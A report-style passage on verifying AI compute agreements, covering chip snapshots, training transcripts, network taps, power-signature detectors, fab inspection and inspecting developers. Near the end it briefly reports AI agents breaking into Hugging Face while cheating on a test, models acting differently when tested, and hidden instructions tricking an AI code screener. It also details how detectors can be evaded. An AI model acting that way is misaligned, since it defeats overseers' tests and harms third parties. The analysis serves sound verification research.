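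Scher and colleagues would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centers, and rely more on automated monitoring. Governments may not agree otherwise, but this also makes those sites the obvious place for a forbidden training run. One compromise is to hide a site's details without reducing the number of checks. Inspectors could count covered servers, meter the whole building's power and search whatever leaves it. That might be enough for a small site. At the power consumption assumed earlier, a 100 kW building could run about 63 H100s, which would need more than a year to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A large military data center could reach that total in days, so limiting its power would not be enough.

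## Checking what declared chips computed

Even a perfect inventory cannot show whether permitted chips have run a forbidden job. In one week, ten thousand registered H100s could answer customers' questions or complete two training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each. Inspectors need evidence of what the chips computed to tell which they did, and developers will want to provide it without revealing their models.

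Much of the research on this problem builds on a scheme that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit set out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

### Snapshots, transcripts and reruns

While a chip trains a model, its memory holds some of the model's weights. Every training step changes them, so their exact values are a fingerprint of the run so far. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (low-level software from the chip maker) would occasionally freeze the chip and copy these weights to the developer's storage. It would also compute a hash of the copy, a short code that practically no other file would produce, and save the hash where the developer cannot change it. The firmware has to take these snapshots at random times, because a developer who knew the schedule could briefly swap in the weights of a harmless model.

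The developer keeps a training transcript. It contains the run's settings, the training data in the order they were used, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved during the run.

Inspectors then choose chips at random, carry out the usual checks of identity and tampering, and read the stored hashes. For every hash, the developer must produce the matching snapshot and the transcript of the run it came from. Inspectors repeat parts of that run to test whether the transcript leads to the snapshot. If it does, they know how much computation and what data the run used, and can compare this with the agreement's rules. A developer who has no transcript for a snapshot fails the inspection. Developers need transcripts even for small runs, because a fragment of a model doesn't show how large the run was.

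AI chips can also do other work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit knows of no simple way for the firmware to distinguish it from training. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt from saving snapshots, and the scheme could verify only the rest. Many legacy chips may also lack the security features the scheme needs.

### How many chips to sample

A sampled chip is useful evidence only if it took part in the forbidden run and saved a snapshot during it. The chance of both is

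*q = (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ))*

and the number of chips to sample in each monitoring period is

*s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)] × (Tₘ ÷ T)*

Here *H* is the size of the run in FLOP, *a* is the FLOP one chip performs in a day, *T* is the length of the run in days and *C* is the number of chips the owner has. Each chip saves *f* snapshots a day on average, *Tₘ* is the length of the monitoring period in days, and *p* is the desired chance of catching the run. The second formula is the one for sampling servers, solved for the number of checks and adjusted for runs that last several monitoring periods.

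One of Shavit's examples is a run the size of Google's PaLM, a 2022 language model that took 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose the owner has 100,000 H100s, and both the run and the monitoring period last 30 days. A chip performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day at peak speed, so the run needs 988 chips, or 0.99% of the total. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a 95% chance of saving at least one. That makes *q* 0.94%, so inspectors need to sample 245 chips a month, or about 2,980 a year, for a 90% chance of detecting the run.

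Finishing sooner would not help the developer. With 10,000 chips the run would take three days, and only about a quarter of those chips would save a snapshot. But a tenth of the owner's chips would have taken part, so *q* rises to 2.6% and the same 245 samples would detect the run 99.8% of the time. Monthly visits would be enough, because the snapshots would still be there after the run ended.

A snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit *H* does not prove a violation, so Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit. To catch runs that reach 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would therefore need to set *H* at 5 × 10²³ FLOP and sample about 1,250 of the 100,000 chips each month.

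Several companies could also each contribute a few chips to the same run, so inspectors may have to treat all the world's chips as if they had one owner. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could catch a 10²⁵ FLOP run anywhere among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, about 2,300 inspectors would be needed. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

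### Could a developer fake the transcript?

Repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would repeat only parts of it. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method for developers who want to prove that they trained a model themselves. The inspector picks two neighboring checkpoints, trains from the earlier one on the data listed in the transcript, and compares the resulting weights with those of the later one. The segment passes if the two sets of weights are close enough.

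The inspector cannot demand an exact match, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thousands of chips working in parallel don't always add their results in the same order, so two repetitions of the same run gradually diverge even when nobody has cheated.

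The test has to tolerate this drift, and cheaters can exploit the tolerance. Shavit cites two papers that describe fake transcripts able to pass the original test. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) tried several kinds of attack on a revised version, checking 50 of 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), which took 6.1% of the original training time. The only attack with any success was to train part of the model honestly and fake the rest. If ten of the 1,000 epochs were fake, 50 random checks would have about a 40% chance of hitting at least one of them. The revised version aims only to make cheating unprofitable, and a state might be willing to cheat at a loss.

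Proof-of-training-data checks whether the developer really used the data in the transcript. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) bases its test on the fact that a model usually does a little better on examples it has just seen than on examples it has not. If a checkpoint does no better on the examples listed just before it, the list is probably false. The developer also commits to a random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in the run. The data test takes so little compute that a verifier can use it on every segment and save reruns, which take more compute, for a few of them. Together with older tests, these methods caught every attack on proof-of-learning published by then.

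A state breaking a treaty would be a harder opponent than the attackers in these papers, who usually want to avoid the cost of training. A state might spend twice the cost of the original run to disguise it, and would have the true transcript to work from. Shavit suggests that developers submit a hash of their data and settings before training begins, when they cannot yet know what weights the snapshots will contain. He also suggests that they generate every model's starting weights from a short seed, so that nobody can present one long run as a series of short ones. Inspectors could keep some tests secret. He considers a provably secure method an unsolved problem.

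Exact reruns would remove the tolerance the attacks rely on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) says that inference is often already repeatable to the last bit if the chips, software and batches of requests are the same. DeepSeek has released software that makes it repeatable even when the batches differ. The inspecting party would still need identical chips, or a program that imitates them exactly.

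### Recording what enters and leaves

Inspectors could also record a data center's network traffic, which requires no change to the chips. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that sits on every cable between the data center and the outside world. It computes hashes of all the data passing through and sends only the hashes to the inspecting party, while the developer stores the data. Later, inspectors pick hashes at random, and the developer must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation to check that the declared model gives those outputs. As with servers, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the number of records.

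The device must also stop the developer from smuggling out a secretly trained model inside ordinary traffic. It overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing cannot carry one either. Both sides contribute to any random numbers it needs. Optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends, so neither has to trust a processor that the other controls.

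The weak point is the text that the model produces. If reruns are slightly inexact, the developer can encode a message by choosing among several acceptable outputs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second would leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. A site with 10,000 chips would take about 46 days. Exact reruns would prevent most of this leakage.

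The device keeps a model produced by a forbidden run inside the building, provided inspectors also stop people from carrying out storage drives or using hidden transmitters. It does not prevent the run itself. Some valuable results, such as the answer to a scientific question, are small enough to leak even through a very slow channel. Nobody has built the hardware yet, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

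### Limiting bandwidth

Large training runs need fast connections because the chips must repeatedly combine the corrections each has calculated for the model's weights. Serving a finished model needs much less communication with the outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a connection out of it that is just fast enough for text.

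Chips exchange far more data in training than they send out when generating text. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, 128 chips produce at most about one megabyte of text a second. Training a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, involves sharing about 200 gigabytes of corrections to those weights at a time. Sending them once through a connection sized for text would take more than two days, and ordinary training shares them thousands of times.

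Inspectors would need access to the cables and switches but not to the developer's code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers the method feasible with small changes to existing technology, but warns that researchers are finding ways to train across slow connections. A single group of chips could also train a model by itself. At the speed assumed earlier, a group of 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 226 days and 10²⁵ FLOP in about six years, so an agreement with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would need smaller groups or another form of monitoring.

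### Recognizing training from outside

A chip's power consumption follows a different pattern during training than during inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, exchange results, then calculate again. Power use rises and falls with each cycle, which takes about a second. During inference, power use is less regular because requests arrive at uneven intervals.

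Researchers have tested several ways of detecting the difference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chips' own measurements of power, memory use and activity. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe around a chip's power cable and took ten million readings a second. Both teams trained classifiers on labeled examples of training, inference and other work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the one-second cycle in a whole building's power consumption. They used a simulated data center because they had no measurements from a real one.

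Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether a chip was doing anything other than its declared work. He recorded the current of an Nvidia H200 chip during permitted work and flagged later readings that looked different, so the method needs no examples of cheating.

| Method | Tested on | When nobody is hiding training | When somebody is |
|---|---|---|---|
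| The chip's own measurements (Rahman and Tajdari) | Nine types of chip | 98% accuracy | Detects as little as 43% of the best-disguised training |
| Current probe with a classifier (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads | 97% accuracy | Detects at least 99% for three of four disguises |
| Current probe compared with declared work (Kimpson) | One chip running one small model | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | Detects 188 of 188 hidden episodes, typically within 3 seconds |
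| Power meter for a whole building (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulated data center | Detects at least 96% of runs within five minutes | Detects at least 87% of runs within a day |

In the two classifier studies, the most successful disguise was to train only a small set of added weights and dilute this training with other work. It reduced Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate to between 48% and 88%, but a second test that looks for each weight update brought the rate back to at least 98%. The disguise is also of limited use for cheating, because training a new model from scratch requires adjusting all its weights.

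The only method that hid training from the building's power meter was to vary the amount of work in each cycle drastically, which made learning less efficient. In small experiments, the developer needed 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model. On 10,000 H100s, a run equivalent to 10²⁴ FLOP would then take about six to eleven days instead of three. But the simulation left out two other possible ways to evade the meter. A developer could install batteries large enough to smooth the building's power use, or train without keeping the chips synchronized.

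One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but probes on 10,000 chips would produce more than a thousand an hour. Inspectors could choose to respond only when many chips raised the alarm together, as they would in a large training run, but Kimpson's test covered one chip and so cannot show how well that would work. The day-long test of a building's power would be easier to manage, because its false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about one false alarm every ten days across the 96 sites in Epoch AI's catalogue.

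Kimpson also found that an operator could defeat his detector by secretly training a model while inspectors record the permitted work, which makes the detector treat training as normal. In one test, adding 18 corrupted five-second samples to 340 genuine ones made the detector miss a training run that shared the chip with inference. The detector still caught undisguised training, so a simple check would have suggested that it was working. Inspectors would therefore have to control the recording closely and repeat it on several days, because the signal changes over time. With a reference recorded in one session, the detector wrongly flagged 29% of permitted inference on other days.

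### Reinforcement learning

Sorting work into training and inference undercounts training when inference is part of it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the computation. If it takes 80%, a classifier would recognize only 2 × 10²³ FLOP of a 10²⁴ FLOP run as training. A more accurate classifier would not fix this, because the chips producing the attempts are doing inference. An agreement would have to specify whether the computation used to produce attempts counts toward its limit.

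Bandwidth limits have a similar problem. Most chips in such a run send out text, which the limits permit, and one group of 128 chips could adjust the weights. Sending the updated weights back over the slow connections would still delay the run, unless the developer sent only small changes.

Snapshots and reruns are more promising. If a developer says that some chips are only serving a finished model, the weights in the chips' memory should stay the same. If the weights kept changing between snapshots, that would show the claim was false. Rerunning recorded traffic would show it too, because the declared model would no longer produce the recorded text.

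A permitted reinforcement learning run is harder to check than ordinary training. The developer cannot submit a hash of the data beforehand because the model produces the data during the run, and Shavit does not see an obvious solution. The developer could perhaps commit to the tasks, scoring program and random seeds, and record the model's attempts as they occur. Inspectors would then repeat some of the attempts and some of the weight updates.

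### Forbidden work behind permitted work

A developer could hand over only genuine transcripts and still use the remaining chip time for a forbidden run. Inspectors can look for this with compute accounting, which compares the total chip time the declared work needed with the time available. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters or other sensors to estimate how much work the chips actually did, and reruns to check the declarations.

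How accurately inspectors must account for chip time depends on the compute limit. A site with 100,000 H100s has 36.5 million chip-days a year, and a 10²⁴ FLOP run needs about 29,000 of them. To rule out one such run in a year, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9% of the site's chip time, which seems unrealistic. To rule out a 10²⁵ FLOP run, they could leave almost 0.8% unexplained. A 10²⁷ FLOP run would be hard to miss because it would take most of the site's chip time for the year.

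A developer could free up chip time for undeclared work by understating how efficiently its software runs. Suppose its chips achieve 40% of their peak speed but it reports 30%. A quarter of their useful capacity is then free for other work, which on 10,000 H100s would be enough for a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 12 days. Inspectors could expose this by rerunning some of the declared work and measuring how much time and power it takes. Estimating the best speed a given job could achieve is one of the technical problems that Baker and colleagues list as unsolved.

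### Confidential models and what each side must trust

A training transcript contains nearly everything a rival would want to steal, including the data, the methods and the model. Shavit proposes that the developer give inspectors only hashes and bring the full transcript to a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides have vetted and cut off from outside networks. The cluster would repeat the chosen segments, run the agreed tests and report only whether the transcript had passed.

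Such a cluster would face the same mutual suspicion as other shared inspection equipment. Cankaya and colleagues think the two sides would have less need to trust the chips inside the verification facility if network taps controlled everything that entered and left it.

Sensors can also reveal secrets, though they seem less intrusive. Rahman and Tajdari cite an earlier demonstration that the magnetic field around a chip's power cables can reveal the structure of the model it is running. A slow meter for a whole building should reveal much less than a fast probe on every chip.

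| Method | What inspectors have to trust | What the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and transcripts | The firmware and the register of chips; that their tests can recognize a fake transcript | The cluster that repeats the training |
| Network recording | That no data leave by another route | The facility that repeats the computation |
| The chip's own measurements | Software on a machine that the developer controls | That the measurements do not expose the model |
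| Current probes | That no training took place while they recorded the permitted work | That the probes do not expose the model |
| Power meter for a building | That no battery is smoothing the load | That its power use gives little away |
| Bandwidth limits | That there are no hidden connections | Inspectors who handle its network equipment |

Cost may also influence which methods governments accept. Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1% increase in training costs much more easily than a 20% increase, and he warns that very strict verification can make states less likely to comply. He suggests looking for cheap checks that can trigger expensive ones. For example, every large site could have a power meter, and inspectors could request transcripts and reruns when its readings did not match the declared work.

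## Inspecting chip factories

Monitoring declared data centers achieves little if new chips can go to undeclared sites. Inspectors could start tracking chips at the factories, which are far fewer than data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts fewer than 20 plants that make the most advanced chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of that work recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, partly because many data centers do not train AI.

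### From wafer to finished chip

A chip factory, or fab, starts with wafers, thin discs of silicon that are usually 300 millimeters across. Lithography machines print a pattern on each wafer with light, and other machines etch the pattern and add material. The fab repeats this for dozens of layers, which takes roughly three months for an advanced chip. The finished wafer holds a grid of identical circuits called dies. After testing, the good dies go to a packaging plant, which mounts one or more of them beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The packaged chips then go through a final test.

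| Step | Main companies | What inspectors can count |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Machines, and wafers that pass through them |
| Wafer processing | TSMC (Taiwan); SMIC (China) | Wafers started and finished, dies that pass the test |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Stacks shipped |
| Packaging | TSMC | Dies and memory stacks received, chips completed |
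| Final testing | Specialist test companies, many of them in Taiwan | Chips passed and rejected |

TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, according to *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It adds that most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's five-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants can run. (Names like "five-nanometer" refer to generations of technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones.) Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this concentration makes it feasible to monitor production. Some newer AI chips use TSMC's three-nanometer process, so the list of plants to monitor will change.

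### Advanced production in China

China's chip industry is also very concentrated. SMIC is the only Chinese company making seven-nanometer-class chips for other firms, and it used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026, as James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Fifteen chipmakers are competing for its scarce seven-nanometer capacity, according to a commentary by Liang and Li (2026), *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*.

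Export restrictions prevent SMIC from buying ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines need more steps to print difficult patterns, and each step can introduce errors. SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, is therefore probably lower and less predictable than TSMC's.

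This makes inspections harder, because an inspector can't estimate SMIC's output by counting EUV machines, and DUV machines also make ordinary chips for phones and cars. Foreign sales records will become less useful too. Kwang and Lee report that China is said to be mass-producing its own advanced DUV machines. The chip designer MetaX says that in May it began mass-producing an AI chip with an entirely domestic process, according to Global Times' *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (2026).

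The boundary of a factory can be unclear. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-a-Mole* describes two SMIC fabs that share an overhead track for moving wafers between buildings. They work as one factory, but US export rules treat them as two. Inspectors who watched the exits of only one building would miss wafers leaving through the other.

### How uncertain yield can hide chips

A fab's output is:

*good dies = wafers processed × usable positions per wafer × yield*

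Suppose a fab processes 1,000 wafers a month. Each wafer has room for 60 dies, which is realistic for a die as large as the H100's, and 70% of the dies work. The fab then makes 42,000 working dies a month. If each finished chip contains two dies, that is enough for 21,000 chips.

Inspectors can count wafers and positions fairly easily, but yield is harder to check. It rises as engineers improve a process and falls when something goes wrong, so a poor figure need not look suspicious. A fab could report a lower yield than it achieved and divert the difference. The table shows the result of one month's diversion if the true yield is 70% and each finished chip is as fast as an H100:

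| Reported yield | Hidden dies | Hidden chips | Time they need for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 600 | 300 | 96 days |
| 65% | 3,000 | 1,500 | 19 days |
| 60% | 6,000 | 3,000 | 10 days |
| 50% | 12,000 | 6,000 | 5 days |

An error of one percentage point in the yield estimate would hide 3,600 chips over a year. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 16 two-die chips together outside monitored sites. Those chips need only 32 dies, or 0.05% of this fab's monthly die positions. No yield estimate will be accurate enough to reveal so few missing dies, so inspectors would have to account for individual dies.

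### Checking against memory and packaging

Inspectors can make a second estimate of chip output from memory deliveries, which does not depend on the fab's yield. Suppose each chip needs eight HBM stacks. A fab that claims a 60% yield should have enough dies for 18,000 chips, which need 144,000 stacks. If the packaging plant has used 168,000, the extra 24,000 stacks are enough for the 3,000 hidden chips.

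Packaging plants receive dies that have already passed a test, so they probably lose a smaller and steadier share of them. If they spoil between 2% and 5% of chips, 168,000 stacks correspond to between 19,950 and 20,580 finished chips. That is a range of about 600 chips, compared with 3,000 if inspectors know only that the yield is between 60% and 70%.

A state could evade this check by stockpiling HBM before the agreement or making its own in secret. Inspectors would therefore need an inventory of the state's HBM when the agreement starts, and access to any factories that could make more. HBM is made of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, so in China those factories would include CXMT's, the country's main DRAM maker. A chip designer could also use fewer stacks or slower memory, which would somewhat reduce the chip's performance.

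### What inspectors would do

Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. This maximum can be far higher than what the factory needs to produce. For example, a machine that exposes 100 wafers an hour for 600 hours a month can process 4,000 wafers a month if each wafer must go through it 15 times. A factory that needs to process only 1,000 wafers a month would use a quarter of that capacity.

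To count more precisely, inspectors could read the machines' logs or attach instruments to the machines. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* proposes such instruments and suggests comparing the fab's reported output with its purchases of materials. A fab that bought enough materials for 1,200 wafers but reported making 1,000 would have to explain the difference. Inspectors would also check the building for secret rooms and undeclared machines, as they would at data centers.

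Inspectors need to check rejected dies as carefully as good ones. In the example with a reported yield of 60%, the fab claims 24,000 rejects, of which 6,000 work. If all 24,000 are in the reject bin, inspectors who retest 20 at random have a 99.7% chance of finding a working one. If the fab has already removed the working dies, the bin is 6,000 short. The fab could fill the gap with broken dies from elsewhere, so inspectors should check which wafer and position each reject came from. They would then watch the rejects being destroyed.

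Chipmakers can also use some defective dies. Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 processing blocks switched on, which lets it use dies with small defects. A die that fails the standard for one product may still work in a slower one. The agreement would therefore have to define a reject as a die that cannot do useful AI work, and inspectors would need a test for that.

Inspectors would also take sample chips, some halfway through production, to check for any features the agreement requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a state might add a hidden weakness during production, and suggests the parties examine each other's designs as well as the finished chips.

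The last job is to register each chip. The factory could give each die a permanent electronic identifier at its first test. The packaging plant would then record which dies and memory stacks went into which chip, and inspectors would enter the finished chip in a register before it left the final test. Inspectors would need an explanation for any die that passed its first test but never appeared in the register.

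US export controls already require chip factories (fabs) to do some of these checks. Fabs had struggled to tell when customers misrepresented how powerful their designs were. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes a rule that requires fabs and packaging companies to investigate further before exporting advanced AI chips.

### Visits or permanent monitoring

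Occasional visits suit fabs better than data centers in one respect. Making a wafer takes about three months, so it can't begin and end between monthly visits, as a short training run can.

However, finished wafers are easy to move. At 42 good dies per wafer, 48 wafers contain enough dies for about 1,000 chips and fit in two of the standard boxes that fabs use to carry wafers. A fab could send those boxes out the day after an inspector left, so someone should watch the exits all the time.

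Permanent monitoring is practical because there are so few plants. If each round-the-clock post takes five people, one post at each of 20 plants would take 100 inspectors. The total might be several hundred, because large fabs have several exits and memory and packaging plants would need inspectors too. Cameras and instruments could do some of the monitoring.

The larger cost could come from interrupting production. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* bases its cost estimates on the assumption that inspectors can measure output without stopping the machines, and acknowledges that costs could otherwise be much higher.

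### Could a state hide a factory?

Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert factory for the most advanced AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. It would need hundreds of specialized machines, a steady supply of very pure materials and a lot of electricity. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* adds that running a chip factory takes many engineers and technicians with knowledge that comes only from years of experience. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects that tracking critical equipment such as EUV machines could prevent covert production for years, although very capable AI might help a state find another way to make chips covertly.

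China has already kept part of such an effort secret from the public for months. In December 2025, Reuters revealed that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* reports that the team had finished the machine early that year and that it filled nearly a whole factory floor. According to Semafor, former ASML engineers worked on it under false names, used parts from older ASML machines and aimed to produce working chips by 2028. A factory would be much harder to hide, because it needs many kinds of machine and has to run them reliably.

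The answer changes if older chips are good enough. Nvidia's V100, introduced in 2017, has about an eighth of the H100's speed and can be made without EUV lithography. About 7,900 V100s would match 1,000 H100s and could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in a month. Assuming the same 60 chip positions per wafer and 70% yield, a fab could make them from about 190 wafers.

A state could make so few wafers in a declared factory that normally makes other chips, without needing a secret one. SMIC's total capacity is equivalent to about 500,000 full-size wafers a month, so 190 would be less than 0.04% of it, although only some of its production lines are advanced enough. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that even a covert factory for simpler chips would be easier to find than the data center it supplied. That is probably true of a new building, but it doesn't help inspectors find a few unreported boxes of wafers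 in an existing one.

Older chips also have disadvantages for a cheating state. The V100s would use about 5.4 MW, including cooling and other equipment, compared with 1.6 MW for the H100s, so the data center would be easier to notice. The V100s would also need nearly 32,000 stacks of HBM, unless the state redesigned the chip to use ordinary memory and accepted lower performance.

### The chemical industry as a precedent

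If older chips matter, inspectors have to cover many ordinary chip factories, and permanent monitoring at all of them would be expensive. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, has a similar problem with commercial chemical plants. It sorts chemicals into three schedules by the threat they pose and inspects riskier plants more intensively. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors first tour the plant and draw up a detailed plan, then examine the plant and its records.

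A chip agreement could have similar tiers. Factories that make advanced AI chips or HBM would have permanent inspectors, factories that could make older AI chips would receive random visits, and the rest would only submit declarations. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* likewise argues for stronger checks on the chips where a successful attack would do the most harm, because no single technique gives enough protection.

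The OPCW's inspections show that governments will let international inspectors into ordinary commercial factories. But chip inspectors would have to register every item that leaves a plant, which OPCW inspectors do not have to do. The IAEA's accounting of nuclear material is a closer model for that task.

### Trade secrets and the countries that must take part

Chipmakers guard their yields and production methods, and a fab also holds the designs of customers who compete with each other. Managed access can keep inspectors away from some of this, but yield is hard to protect because anyone who knows the number of wafers and good dies can calculate it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* suggests neutral verification bodies and privacy-preserving data sharing. A neutral body could, for example, compare the fab's figures with memory deliveries and report only whether they matched. This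 would conflict with the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would give the United States and China all the data.

An agreement between those two countries would not by itself give inspectors access to most of the supply chain. Inspectors would need Taiwan's cooperation for access to TSMC, South Korea's for SK Hynix and Samsung, and the Netherlands' for ASML's sales and service records. Japanese companies supply much of the world's silicon wafers and light-sensitive chemicals, along with machines that process wafers and test chips. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* finds that the United States and its allies have an advantage at nearly every step.

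Taiwan is the most difficult case politically, because China claims it as its own territory and would object to a treaty that treated it as a state. Inspections are still possible, as the IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear facilities for decades even though Taiwan is not a member.

If a government refused to let inspectors in, the draft by Scher and colleagues would require production at its untracked fabs to stop. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that satellite images and electricity monitoring can confirm a shutdown, so inspectors could check this from outside. Stopping TSMC's advanced fabs would cut off most of the world's new AI chips, and Taiwan would bear much of the cost. The United States and China would therefore probably have to offer Taiwan and the other chipmaking economies something in return, such as a say in how the inspections work.

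## Inspecting AI developers

Inspectors could have a complete record of what a data center computed and still not know why its owner wanted the computation. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the maximum in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The company might be improving a translation program, or it might be testing a new method that it plans to use secretly on a larger scale. Chip records and power readings could look the same in both cases. To find out which, inspectors would have to read the company's plans and code, test its models and talk to its staff.

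Wasil and colleagues propose inspecting AI developers to verify compliance. Inspectors would check that a developer runs only authorized code and carries out the safety tests it promised. A state could evade these inspections by moving the work to an organization that never registered as an AI developer.

### Documents, code, models and staff

Research plans, budgets and meeting notes are the best evidence of a run's purpose, and often the only evidence of work that has not started. In his 2026 paper on research restrictions, Scher notes that researchers often leave a paper trail because they benefit from recording their ideas and experiments. A company could show inspectors a second, harmless set of documents, so inspectors would compare the documents with product releases and records of chip use. Scher also mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code. This would make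 the record hard to change later, but the company could still leave code out from the start.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has tried one kind of document review on a report in which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, assessed the risk of sabotage by its AI (METR, 2025). METR concluded that Anthropic had good enough reasons for its redactions and had marked them accurately, which gave the public some reassurance without revealing the redacted material. But Anthropic had written the report itself and was cooperating, and it would be much harder to review a state that was hiding a violation.

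Code review can show which algorithms a developer uses and which safeguards it has installed. Inspectors would have to confirm that the code they read is the code that ran, for example by repeating parts of a training run. Large developers also produce more code than people could read, so Scher proposes that an AI screen it and report only possible violations. Inspectors would then have to make sure that the AI screens all the code and that nobody can trick it, perhaps by hiding instructions in the code.

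Model tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, or that it fails a safety test its developer says it passed. Scher suggests also using them to look for unexplained jumps in ability. If an agreement stops both larger training runs and better algorithms, models should stop improving, so such a jump would suggest a violation. But nobody can predict a model's abilities well enough to treat the jump as proof.

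A reassuring test result is weaker evidence than an alarming one. The developer may have supplied a less capable model, which inspectors could detect if they had hashes of the real model's weights. The model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. A test may also come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

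Interviews can reveal intentions that nobody wrote down. In a semi-structured interview, inspectors ask everyone the same main questions and follow up on the answers, so they can look for contradictions between colleagues. Employees may have rehearsed their answers, or may not know what the project is for. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country could oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by the inspectors. That protects the researcher from foreign pressure, but it could put an official of the inspected state in the room, which would deter most people from reporting a violation.

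### Verifying restrictions on research

Scher's paper does not define exactly which research would be forbidden. Following the draft agreement, it assumes that states would restrict research likely to make the most advanced AI more capable, and possibly the design of better AI chips. They might also restrict work that would undermine verification, such as methods for training a model on computers spread across many locations. The draft distinguishes banned research from controlled research, which may continue under monitoring.

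Small experiments are the main difficulty for inspectors. Eight H100s were enough for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In less than four days, they can perform the roughly 10²¹ FLOP required. That amount of compute is a tenth of the level at which the draft agreement starts to monitor training, and the agreement allows twice as many chips outside monitored sites. A forbidden experiment could therefore run on legal hardware that, as far as Scher knows, inspectors cannot reliably find. Inspectors would have even less evidence of an idea that nobody has tested yet.

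Researchers' need to test ideas at larger scale helps inspectors somewhat. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and Scher cites research showing that the benefits of several of the most important innovations vary with scale. To find out whether an idea advances AI, researchers may need a cluster large enough for inspectors to notice. Experts disagree about how much a chip shortage would slow researchers down.

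A ban would also discourage people from doing the research. Scher informally guesses that criminalizing the work would cut the effort put into it to 1–10% of its earlier level. If there are 20,000 specialists, 1% is still the equivalent of 200 full-time researchers.

Scher considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, a known company that mostly obeys the law, and academics acting on their own. The paper lists 28 measures against them, in rough order of priority within each group. Some of the measures would prevent violations without detecting them.

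| Target | Measure | Scher's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblower programs | Among the most effective; easy to start and hard to abuse |
| | Intelligence on known high-risk targets | Well established and among the most effective |
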